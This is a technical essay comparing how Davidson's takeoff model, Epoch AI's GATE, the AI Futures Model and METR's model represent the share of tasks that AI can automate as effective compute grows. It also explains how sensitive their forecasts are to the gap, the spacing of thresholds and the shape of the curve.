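In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by the share of all labour income that people earn while doing it. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so a task that people are paid $500 billion a year to do counts for 1%. Davidson has in mind the smallest subtasks, each of which AI either can or can't do. "Giving medical advice" would be too coarse to count as one task, because AI might manage some of it and not the rest.

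Nobody has a list of such subtasks, and Davidson accepts that his measures of AI capability are mostly hard to observe, at least today. This makes any automation curve difficult to fit, because a forecaster can estimate the compute in a training run but can't directly measure the share of tasks the resulting AI could automate.

The models' automation shares also cover different sets of tasks. Davidson put the share at under 1% in 2023, while *GATE* starts at 10% in 2025 because it includes tasks that computers automated long ago, such as reading printed characters. METR's starting share, 25% to 50% in January 2026, covers only AI research. These figures are compatible, but the same threshold means different things in different models.

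### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's shorter post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes the curve with two points, at 20% and 100% of tasks, and interpolates between them. The model's code adds more points. It defines a unit as the seventh root of the effective FLOP gap and places each threshold a fixed number of units below the requirement for all tasks. With a gap of 10,000, one unit is a factor of about 3.7, or four-sevenths of an order of magnitude.

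| Share of tasks | Threshold in the code | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10³⁶ |
| 50% | top / unit⁴ | 10^33.7 |
| 20% | top / unit⁷ | 10³² |
| 10% | top / unit^8.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | top / unit^9.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | top / unit^10.5 | 10³⁰ |

Between these points, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. In the example, 10³⁴ is one-eighth of the way from the 50% point to the 100% point, so AI can do 50% plus an eighth of the remaining 50%, or about 56% of tasks. A single straight line from 20% to 100% would give 60%.

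The spacing makes the curve steeper as it rises. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 percentage points to the share of automated tasks near the bottom of the curve and about 22 near the top.

#### The requirement for all tasks

The 10³⁶ figure comes from Cotra's biological anchors report. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Cotra started from the compute it would take to train the human brain. Some data supports this, but the step from brains to machines is a judgement. *GATE* reports Cotra's estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life. Davidson's requirement is a trillion times larger, which implies that 2020 algorithms needed a trillion times as much computation as a person to learn the same work.

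Forecasts based on comparisons with the brain have a mixed record. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles vision. At the usual rate of improvement in chips, machines would have closed that gap by about 2016, which *GATE* calls remarkably accurate. But in 1988 he expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved that forecast to 2040.

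#### The gap

For the gap, Davidson collected several weak clues, which suggest quite different sizes.

One estimate of the gap comes from comparing AI models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. After trying both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI across the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude wide. Extrapolated benchmark results suggested that larger GPT models would solve some tests about four orders of magnitude of compute before others. Davidson expected a wider gap for paid work because it is more varied than benchmarks.

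Data on human brain size suggest a smaller gap. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that relation held over a much wider range, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points. Davidson called this a heroic extrapolation, but thought 120 points might be enough to cross the gap. Training an AI model ten times larger takes roughly 100 times as much compute, so the gap would then be two orders of magnitude. If the compute needed for learning grew only in proportion to size, the gap would be one order of magnitude.

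Training methods could widen the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. An AI might learn the first 20% from exercises lasting a few seconds but need exercises lasting a month to learn the rest. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, and training would need correspondingly more compute. The gap could be narrower if automating only part of a job is difficult. If firms have to rearrange a whole job before AI can usefully do any of it, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may already be close to AI that can do everything.

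Davidson thought that about 10²⁷ operations, 300 times the compute of the best AI of the time, would still be too little to automate 20% of tasks. If so, the gap is less than nine orders of magnitude.

The compute ratios and the IQ correlation are observations, but turning either into a share of paid work requires a guess. Davidson chose a gap of four because gaps below about two seemed inconsistent with how AI's abilities grow with training compute, and gaps much above five seemed inconsistent with the evidence from brains. Four is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on judgment as well as data.

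#### The spacing

The spacing between thresholds has less support than either end point. Davidson expected that going from 1% to 20% of tasks would take at least roughly as large an increase in effective compute as going from 20% to 100%. With his best guesses, the first step would take about four orders of magnitude, but the code allows less than two.

Using one unit for the whole curve also links tasks that may be unrelated. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10³⁹ operations and leaves the 20% point at 10³². The gap is now seven orders of magnitude and the unit is a factor of ten, so the 5% threshold falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. This change cuts the compute needed for the easiest tasks by a factor of about 12, which in the full model can bring forward the point at which investors wake up.

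### *GATE*

*GATE* uses one straight line in place of Davidson's spaced points:

share = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (Δ − *d*) / Δ

Here *f*₀ is the share of tasks that computers can already do, Δ is the width of the gap in orders of magnitude, and *d* is the number of orders of magnitude that remain before AI can do every task. The share is *f*₀ when effective compute is below the gap and 100% when it is above. With *GATE*'s starting share of 10% and a gap of four orders of magnitude, effective compute of 10³⁴ is two orders of magnitude short of full automation. AI can then do 10% plus half of the other 90%, or 55% of tasks.

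This is close to the 56% from Davidson's curve, but the gap in this formula runs from the starting share to 100%, while Davidson's runs from 20% to 100%. AI can therefore do 10% of tasks at 10³² and doesn't reach 20% until 10^32.4. Widening the gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude puts the 20% point back at 10³² and raises the share at 10³⁴ to 60%. Copying Davidson's gap into *GATE* without this adjustment leaves only 3.6 orders of magnitude between 20% and 100%, because the 20% point moves up while the requirement for 100% stays at 10³⁶.

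*GATE*'s own default settings differ from the example.

| Parameter | Default | Range offered to users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Starting share of tasks | 10% | 5% to 20% | Spending on computing, and a study of past automation |
| Gap, as a fraction of the distance from the largest existing training run to the full requirement | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Expectations about the next decade |
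| Orders of magnitude of running compute that replace one of training compute | 2 | 1 to 4 | Research on trading one for the other |
| Largest increase in running compute per task | 10⁵ | 10³ to 10⁷ | The same research |

The starting share has the most data behind it. Spending on computing had risen to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. This is compatible with computers doing 10% of tasks, because work that computers do becomes cheap and takes up little spending. But the conversion from 0.1% to 10% relies on *GATE*'s equations and its assumption about how much compute each task needs. Separately, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the net change in the task content of production in the United States between 1987 and 2017 was about 10%. Their method is quite different, so the agreement is mildly reassuring.

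The gap has much weaker support. Epoch AI cites studies suggesting that AI could automate or affect a substantial amount of work over the following decade. On the trends of the time, a decade would add about five orders of magnitude of compute and bring the largest training run to about 10^30.5, roughly six orders of magnitude short of the full requirement. Dividing six by the roughly 11 orders of magnitude between the largest run at the start of 2025 and the full requirement gives 0.55. The explanation beside the table of defaults gives 0.52, which makes the gap 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 5.9. The gap is therefore largely an expectation about dates converted into compute, so using it to forecast when automation will begin comes close to assuming the answer.

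Because the gap is set as a fraction, it also changes with the full requirement. If a user keeps the fraction the same, raising the requirement to 10⁴¹ widens the gap to more than eight orders of magnitude, and lowering the requirement to 10³³ narrows it to four.

Cotra's requirement and *GATE* also use different units. Cotra assumes the algorithms of 2020, while *GATE* sets software efficiency to one at the start of 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the compute needed for a given result has halved every year. Five years of this would reduce the requirement 32-fold, from 10^36.5 to about 10³⁵ in 2025 units. The difference is small compared with the range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, but larger than the difference between *GATE*'s curve and Davidson's in the worked example.

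#### Letting AI think for longer

AI can sometimes make up for less training by using more compute on each task. It might write many candidate solutions and pick the best one, or reason for longer before answering. *GATE* includes this through a rule for what a training run can achieve:

capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/*m*)

The inference multiplier is the compute spent running the AI on a task divided by the minimum. With *m* set to 2, a hundredfold increase in running compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. The multiplier can't exceed 10⁵, so the largest possible gain is a factor of about 316, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. *GATE* then applies the automation curve to capability instead of training compute.

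In the example, a training run of 10³⁴ is enough for 55% of tasks with the minimum runtime compute. With the largest multiplier, 10^31.5 is enough for the same 55%, and 10³⁴ is enough for all tasks.

Doing every task this way would take an extremely large amount of running compute. The hardest task has a threshold of 10³⁶, which is 100 times the 10³⁴ training run, so the AI needs 100², or 10,000, times the minimum running compute. The default minimum is 10²⁴ operations a year to match one human worker, which means this task needs 10²⁸ a year. In *GATE*, that is all the compute available in the world for running AI at the start of 2025. Anyone who claims that AI can do a certain share of tasks at 10³⁴ therefore has to specify how much running compute they allow.

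The exchange rate between training compute and running compute comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, who compared techniques for trading one for the other. They estimate that running compute can be increased by two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. *GATE* takes the middle of that range and adds one order of magnitude, because developers can also train a model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. It applies the same limit to every task. This limit is probably too high for work such as negotiation, because generating many answers, one way to use more running compute, works best when a computer can check them.

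### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model's curve for coding is a logistic, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. A logistic in the logarithm of effective compute has the form

share = *A* / (1 + (*M* / *E*)^*v*)

where *E* is effective compute, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the level at which the share is half the ceiling, and *v* sets how steeply the curve rises. These three numbers are its degrees of freedom, and choosing them fixes the whole curve.

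The AI Futures Project sets the curve's ceiling at 105% by default. A share above 100% has no meaning, and the extra five points are there only so that the curve crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of 100%, it would approach full automation of coding but never reach it. The point where the curve crosses 100% corresponds to Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 105% figure seems somewhat arbitrary to Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model.

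With the ceiling chosen, two points determine the rest of the curve: the share of coding that AI does today and the effective compute at Automated Coder. A forecaster can estimate the second point from time horizons, coding uplift or revenue.

#### Time horizons

METR tracks AI's time horizon in coding, which is the length of coding task it can complete. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project accepted that this measure has flaws but considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

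In this method, the forecaster decides what time horizon Automated Coder would have, counts the doublings needed to get there from today's horizon, and converts those doublings into effective compute using the past relationship between the two. Suppose AI now completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time, and Automated Coder must do the same with tasks that take a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The horizon has to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. If each doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, reaching Automated Coder takes about four more orders of magnitude.

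Forecasters can measure the trend in time horizons, but they have to judge what horizon is required. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered his median estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the example, that lowers the requirement by about 1.6 doublings of the horizon, or 0.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

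The change in effective compute from one doubling of time horizon to the next matters more. An AI that can already work alone for a month may need little further improvement to work for two. If ten doublings would take four orders of magnitude of effective compute at a constant rate, they take 2.6 when each needs 10% less than the one before and 6.4 when each needs 10% more. Kwa found that the AI Futures Model's parameter for this effect could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter well.

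#### Uplift and revenue

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Amdahl's law converts an uplift into a share of the work, so an uplift of 10 means AI does 90% of it. A forecaster who has measured uplift at two or more levels of effective compute can fit the curve to those measurements and extrapolate to higher levels. Uplift is closer to the quantity of interest than performance on test problems is. But uplift grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, so the forecaster still has to decide how large an uplift counts as Automated Coder.

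Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI's work outside tests. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, into the $10 billion range. To use this trend, a forecaster picks the revenue that Automated Coder would bring in, finds the date when the trend reaches it, and looks up the effective compute expected by then.

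If revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, expecting Automated Coder at $1 trillion in annual revenue rather than $100 billion delays the forecast by only one year. But growth at that rate can't last long, and revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly firms buy new tools. A company could earn a great deal from software that makes engineers faster without replacing any of them. Revenue is therefore better as a check on the other two methods than as the only basis for placing the threshold.

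#### What the ceiling changes

Once the forecaster has fixed both points, changing the ceiling doesn't move Automated Coder, but it does change the curve on the way there. Suppose AI does 40% of coding today and Automated Coder is four orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Halfway there, AI does 82% of coding if the ceiling is 105% and 90% if it is 101%. Under Amdahl's law, coding would then be about 5.5 times faster with the 105% ceiling and 10 times faster with the 101% ceiling, and no observation supports either ceiling.

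### METR's model

Kwa's model for METR uses the same formula with the ceiling at 100%:

share = 1 / (1 + (*M* / *E*)^*v*)

Here *M* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research. Kwa calls the exponent *v* automation velocity and estimates that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/*v*), which is about 4.5 at the low end and 67 at the high end.

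In the formula, the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't is (*E*/*M*)^*v*, so raising that ratio tenfold takes 1/*v* orders of magnitude of effective compute. The ratio is 1 when AI can do 50% of tasks and 99 when it can do 99%, so going from 50% to 99% takes almost exactly two tenfold increases in the ratio, or about 2/*v* orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| 1/*v* | Increase in effective compute from 50% to 99% | From 99% to 99.9% |
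|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000-fold | about 32-fold |
| 2.1 | about 16,000-fold | about 130-fold |
| 4.2 | about 240 million-fold | about 16,000-fold |

The middle row is included because the researcher David Rein, according to Kwa, would put the range at 2.1 to 4.2. Without the fastest part of Kwa's range, the smallest possible requirement for 99% is about 16 times as large.

Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and says his opinions on the parameters could change. Together, *v* and one point determine the curve. For the point, Kwa estimates that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, equivalent to an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. If the share was already 50%, *M* is that month's effective compute. If it was 25%, *M* is about five times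 that month's effective compute when 1/*v* is 1.5, and about 100 times when 1/*v* is 4.2.

#### Estimating velocity from uplift

Repeated measurements of uplift could replace the guess about *v*. Under Amdahl's law, the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't is equal to uplift minus one. Kwa's curve therefore amounts to a simple claim about uplift:

uplift = 1 + (*E* / *M*)^*v*

Suppose researchers measure an uplift of 1.33 one year and 2 the next, while effective compute grows 13-fold. (This is Kwa's starting rate, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and physical compute 2.6-fold.) Uplift minus one has then tripled, so 1/*v* is about 2.3. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks automated would take about 46,000 times as much effective compute.

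Kwa expects rough estimates of uplift to give much tighter limits than time horizons do. They may, but small errors in uplift become large ones at the top of the curve. The increase needed would be about 700,000-fold if the second measurement had been 1.8 instead of 2, and about 10,000-fold if it had been 2.2. A 10% error either way in one measurement therefore gives a 70-fold range, and studies of how much AI helps programmers are rarely that precise. Several measurements over several years would give a more reliable estimate than two.

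#### Why the curve is logistic

Kwa gives two reasons for using a logistic curve. It is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It also matches the intuition that once AI does more than half of research, each further improvement should let it take over a constant fraction of what is left.

The intuition is plausible for ordinary research work, where the remaining tasks will probably vary considerably in difficulty. It would be wrong if the hardest task were not much harder than the others, because AI would then automate all of them. Kwa ruled out complete automation as one of several deliberately cautious assumptions, not because he had evidence that some research work will always need people.

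### The four curves on one scale

The table below puts all four curves on the scale of the worked example, so that their shapes can be compared separately from their other assumptions. Davidson's formula and *GATE*'s both use a full requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of four orders of magnitude, and *GATE*'s also uses a starting share of 10%. The last two columns show the logistic shapes of the AI Futures Model and METR's model, fitted to Davidson's points at 20% and 50%. These fitted values are illustrations, not forecasts by either group, whose curves cover only AI research.

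| | Davidson | *GATE* | Logistic with 105% ceiling (AI Futures Model) | Logistic with 100% ceiling (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for 20% | 10³² | 10^32.4 | 10³² | 10³² |
| For 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^33.8 | 10^33.7 | 10^33.7 |
| For 90% | 10^35.5 | 10^35.6 | 10^36.1 | 10^36.4 |
| For 99% | just under 10³⁶ | just under 10³⁶ | 10^37.4 | 10^39.4 |
| For 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁶ | 10^37.6 | never |
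| Share at 10³⁴ | 56% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| Share at 10³⁶ | 100% | 100% | 89% | 86% |

The curves agree closely at 10³⁴, and at 10³³ they range only from about 33% to 38%. A forecaster with perfect data up to the halfway point would have trouble telling them apart. But reaching 99% takes more than 1,000 times as much effective compute on METR's curve as on Davidson's. This gap doesn't depend on an extreme setting, since the fitted value of 1/*v* is about 2.8, close to the middle of Kwa's range.

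The difference matters because, by Amdahl's law, the work people still do limits the overall speedup. On Davidson's curve, people have no work left at 10³⁶, so this limit disappears. On METR's curve, they still do 14% of the work, which limits the speedup to about sevenfold.

### Replacing guesses with measurements

*GATE* has an optional setting that represents this problem. The imaginary planner who makes investment decisions starts with several possible automation curves, five by default. They all follow the same path at first, but only one reaches 100%, while each of the others levels off at a lower share. The planner can rule out a curve only when effective compute passes the point where that curve would have levelled off. Epoch AI still assumes that the true curve reaches 100%, so the setting represents the planner's doubt about complete automation but not the possibility that automation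 stops short of 100%.

Davidson's model handles uncertainty by varying the inputs. In Epoch AI's implementation, the *Full Takeoff Model*, each parameter has an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value, which stand for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the forecaster's subjective probability distribution. Varying the requirement and the gap reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about them, but every run uses the same spacing rule. In its guide to *GATE*, Epoch AI recommends the model mainly for the general pattern of AI automation and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

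Kwa suggests several ways to measure the parts of the curve that AI has already reached. To estimate today's share of automated tasks, researchers could run randomised trials of uplift or ask staff at AI companies how much faster they work with AI. They could also collect records of coding agents doing real work and judge how hard each task was and whether the agent succeeded. To estimate velocity, they could repeat uplift studies over time or list the kinds of work that AI takes over each year.

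Kwa also suggests giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones. This would keep the tasks fixed while effective compute varied, and it wouldn't require waiting years for new data. It would still cover only work that people already give to AI. He would also like to test his model against the years before 2026, but he thinks this probably isn't feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

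## Testing how the forecast responds to the automation curve

Much of the automation curve rests on guesses, so a forecaster needs to know which ones affect the forecast most. A sensitivity test changes a model's inputs and records how far the forecast moves. Changing one parameter at a time shows which guess matters most. A Monte Carlo test draws all the parameters at random many times and produces a range of forecasts. Replacing the formula for the curve can expose assumptions that changing the parameters leaves in place.

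### Changing one parameter

Davidson's simplest calculation divides a gap of four orders of magnitude by growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a takeoff of eight years. If growth stays at that rate and the gap varies across his plausible range, from one order of magnitude to eight, takeoff lasts between two and sixteen years. If the gap stays at four orders of magnitude and growth varies between 0.4 and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the slowest and fastest rates in his calculation, takeoff lasts between about six and ten years. On these ranges, better evidence about the gap would narrow the forecast more than better evidence about growth.

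Halving the gap more than halves the length of takeoff, however, because effective compute grows faster at first. It initially grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year because developers can devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to their largest training run. When that share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4. Developers could therefore cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years, covering half of it just by giving one run a larger share of the chips.

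When Davidson varied the inputs of the Full Takeoff Model one at a time, the five that mattered most after the full requirement and the gap were, in order:

- how much speed research loses when more people work on it in parallel;
- how much software improves for a given research effort;
- how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
- how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research;
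- how far extra running compute can replace training compute.

This ranking depends on both the model and the ranges chosen for the parameters. A parameter can rank high because small changes to it have large effects on the forecast, or because the forecaster knows little about it and has given it a wide range.

In *GATE*, users set the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest existing training run and the full requirement. The table below shows the results of *GATE*'s automation formula at the lowest, default and highest settings for this fraction, with the full requirement at its default of 10^36.5.

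| Gap setting | Automation rises above 10% at | Tasks added by each order of magnitude | Share of tasks at 10^31.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10^32.2 | 21 percentage points | 10% |
| 0.55 | 10^30.6 | 15 percentage points | 24% |
| 0.8 | 10^27.9 | 10 percentage points | 48% |

The wider the gap, the earlier automation starts and the more gradually it proceeds. A forecaster who reports only the length of takeoff will therefore miss the change in when automation starts.

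*GATE* also relies on a computer search for the planner's best investment plan, and the search may fail to find it. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes substantially. If it does, the surprise may come from the search rather than the economics. The *GATE* paper advises particular care with the gap, since values below the recommended range can make automation too abrupt for the search to handle well.

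The largest effect of a single parameter is in the AI Futures Model, where Kwa found that the assumption about whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier can move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Setting the parameter so that each doubling is harder than the last can delay Automated Coder indefinitely. The effect also depends on the other inputs. When users assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, one set of other inputs gave 2035 and another gave 2042. A test that changes one parameter around a single baseline can't reveal such interactions.

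Kwa partly avoids this problem in his own model. He fixes one parameter at a series of values, draws the others at random each time, and records the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. Two parameters delay that year the most. One is 1/*v*, the inverse of automation velocity, which measures how much more effective compute AI needs to take over more of the work. The other is β, which measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

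In this model, the growth rate of software efficiency equals research output divided by software efficiency raised to the power β. If software becomes 1,000 times more efficient while research output stays the same, the growth rate falls to about an eighth of its earlier value at β = 0.3, the low end of Kwa's range, and to a thousandth at β = 1, the high end. To keep the growth rate constant, automation would have to raise research output about 8-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second.

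Neither parameter delays the forecast much by itself. The median stays before 2036 unless 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 37 times as much effective compute. With β at 0.9, the median is still 2034. The relative weight given to researchers and computing power also matters little, because both grow quickly in the model.

Kwa's model doesn't use time horizon, but it still requires an estimate of how much capability has to improve before AI can do more of the work. The automation velocity parameter now carries that uncertainty, and his results span a narrower range partly because he gives velocity a fairly narrow range.

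### Drawing every parameter at random

In a Monte Carlo test, the forecaster gives each parameter a probability distribution, then runs the model thousands of times, drawing new values for each run. The results include combinations that changing one parameter at a time would miss, such as a wide gap with slow software progress.

Davidson's 10,000 random draws gave a median takeoff of about three years, compared with five in the single run that used his best guesses.

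The drop looks odd, since the distributions were built around the same best guesses. Part of it came from replacing combinations of parameters that contradicted what AI could do at the time. Davidson drew again whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. For example, if the full requirement were 10³⁰ operations and the gap were five orders of magnitude, his curve would imply that the largest training run he had in mind, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, was already enough for about 15% of cognitive tasks. He kept the full requirement and redrew the other parameters, so low requirements ended up with narrow gaps. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. The rest of the drop came from draws in which AI research was easier to automate than other work.

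Davidson also ran the test with a much lower distribution for the full requirement. In the table, full automation means AI could readily automate every cognitive task in the economy.

| | Median requirement about 10³⁶ | Median requirement about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
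| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054 |

A takeoff longer than about six years is as unlikely under the lower requirement as one longer than twelve years is under the higher requirement. Each range covers only the uncertainty that follows from one set of beliefs. To include doubt about which set to start from, a forecaster would have to mix the two distributions.

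The details of the sampling also affect the tails. Davidson drew half of each parameter's values between its conservative value and best guess, and half between its best guess and aggressive value. No draw could fall outside those limits, which makes extreme results rarer. He also thinks he overestimated the correlations between parameters, which makes extreme results more common. The takeoff figures count only runs that reach full automation by 2100, and at least a tenth of the runs with the higher requirement don't get there until 2100 or later. Because a high requirement tends to go with a slow takeoff, leaving out the late runs probably makes the 90th percentile too low.

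Correlations between parameters matter because slow values may share a cause. Suppose each of two parameters has a one-in-five chance of a slow value. If they are independent, both are slow in 4% of runs. If they share a cause, both can be slow in up to 20% of runs.

Davidson linked several inputs. If spending on software research grows quickly in a given run, spending on chips usually does too, and a higher full requirement usually comes with a wider gap. Kwa instead draws his main inputs independently. His forecast passes 2036 only when 1/*v* and β are both high, so drawing them independently makes late dates rarer than if they tended to rise together. They could plausibly be linked, because if AI research gets harder once the easy problems run out, software will improve more slowly and the remaining research tasks may also be harder to automate.

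### Replacing the curve

Changing the formula affects the forecast most in the part of the curve that nobody has observed. The previous section fitted four curves to a common scale. The table converts them into years, assuming that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and that automation doesn't speed up this growth. The table stops at 99% because the curve in METR's model never reaches 100%.

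| Curve | Years from 20% to 99% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Davidson | 8 |
| *GATE* | 7 |
| Logistic with 105% ceiling (AI Futures Model) | 11 |
| Logistic with 100% ceiling (METR) | 15 |

The logistic curves match Davidson's at 20% and 50%, so the extra three to seven years come entirely from their different shape above 50%.

Investors' doubts about the shape of the automation curve can also change investment before automation reaches the disputed part, which *GATE* can represent with an optional setting for investor uncertainty. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) had the planner assign equal odds to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and eventually reaching all of them. They also made research look less rewarding, because a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. With both changes, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.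 The research change alone barely affected investment, so investor doubt accounts for most of the fall.

Potlogea and Ho then added a third obstacle by preventing workers from moving to tasks that AI couldn't yet do. With all three obstacles, world output grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, whereas with the default settings, growth could exceed 20% when AI had automated only 30%. Even with the obstacles, growth passed 30% a year at around full automation.

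These runs show that the growth forecast doesn't depend on investors being certain. The true automation curve still reaches 100% in them, so they don't test what would happen if automation actually stopped at 30%.

The investment figures also give a reason to doubt the model. The default setting implies that the world should have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho compare that with a much-publicised commitment of $500 billion. Even 15% of world output is roughly thirty times that commitment. They see the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little, but concede that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and they can't identify the main cause. Most of the difference remains with the obstacles they tried, so the error may well lie in something the model leaves out.

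### How harder tasks make easy tasks easier

As the previous section showed, raising the requirement for only the hardest tasks on Davidson's curve also lowers the requirement for the easiest. A forecaster might have good reason to raise only the hardest tasks' requirement. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by reinforcement learning, took about four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-1, a language model of about the same size. If a forecaster believes that scaled-up language models will manage the first 20% of tasks, but comes to think that the hardest tasks need compute-intensive reinforcement learning, the requirement for automating all tasks should rise and the threshold for 20% should stay the same.

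Raising the full requirement in the Full Takeoff Model from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹, while keeping the 20% threshold at 10³², widens the gap between them from four orders of magnitude to seven. AI then reaches 6% of tasks, the point at which investment in AI starts to grow faster, about two and a half years earlier.

The cause is that the code spaces every threshold in the same unit, the seventh root of the gap. Interpolating between the thresholds for 5% and 10% puts the 6% threshold 2.3 units below the 20% threshold:

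6% threshold = 20% threshold ÷ gap^(2.3/7)

With the 20% threshold fixed, a wider gap raises the thresholds above 20% and, because it makes the divisor larger, lowers those below it. A gap of 10⁴ puts the 6% threshold at 10^30.7, and a gap of 10⁷ puts it at 10^29.7, about ten times lower.

Wake-up can come earlier even if a forecaster raises both the 20% and the 100% thresholds. For example, suppose the 100% threshold rises from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap between the two thresholds widens from two orders of magnitude to five. The 20% threshold then rises from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, but the 6% threshold calculated from the formula falls from about 10^26.8 to 10^26.4.

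A critic of the model proposed a different rule, which ties the lower thresholds to the 20% threshold and ignores the gap below that point:

- 10% of tasks: 0.139 × the 20% threshold
- 5%: 0.037 × the 20% threshold
- 0%: 0.01 × the 20% threshold
- 50%: 0.00508 × the full requirement + 0.99492 × the 20% threshold

The multipliers reproduce Davidson's thresholds at his best-guess inputs, so the two curves start out the same and separate only when the inputs change.

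| Share of tasks | Both curves, original inputs | Davidson's rule, harder top | Alternative rule, harder top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10³⁵ | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 6% | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 | 10^30.7 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |

Under the alternative rule, wake-up stays where it was, and takeoff lasts about 11 years, compared with 8.6 under Davidson's rule. Not all of that difference comes from the easy tasks, because the alternative also puts the 50% threshold about 50 times higher, which delays AI's help with research in the middle of takeoff. A cleaner test would change only the thresholds below 20%.

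The same problem appears in reverse if the gap almost disappears. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² operations, and some method of reasoning then lets it do the rest with hardly any more compute. Davidson's rule moves every threshold to about 10³², including those for the easiest tasks. Wake-up comes three years later than before, and full automation comes only a little over one year earlier. Under the alternative rule, wake-up doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts less than a year under both rules.

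Davidson's rule has some justification, because if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, tasks below 20% may be too. The alternative rule doesn't account for that possibility. But a forecaster's evidence for the gap between 20% and 100% is about tasks in that range, and it may have no bearing on the first 5%.

The objection casts doubt on the sensitivity tests, but not on the best-guess result of five years, where the two curves match. Any test that widens the gap also spreads out the early tasks, which accounts for some of the measured effect. A forecaster can avoid this by setting the 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% thresholds separately.

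### Whether a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* concludes from the model that, for a given full requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. Lowering the 20% threshold slows takeoff, but it also means that AI that can speed up research arrives sooner and helps to produce the AI that can do everything else. When Davidson varied the gap, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years, so the 20% milestone must have come five years later.

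This mechanism helps explain why very high requirements delay the forecast less than one might expect. With a full requirement of about 10³⁶ and a gap of four orders of magnitude, Davidson got full automation in 2044. Making the requirement a thousand times higher and widening the gap to six orders of magnitude delayed it only to 2050. The spacing rule is part of the reason. The 20% threshold is ten times higher in the second case, but the 6% threshold is only about twice as high, so investors wake up almost as early as before.

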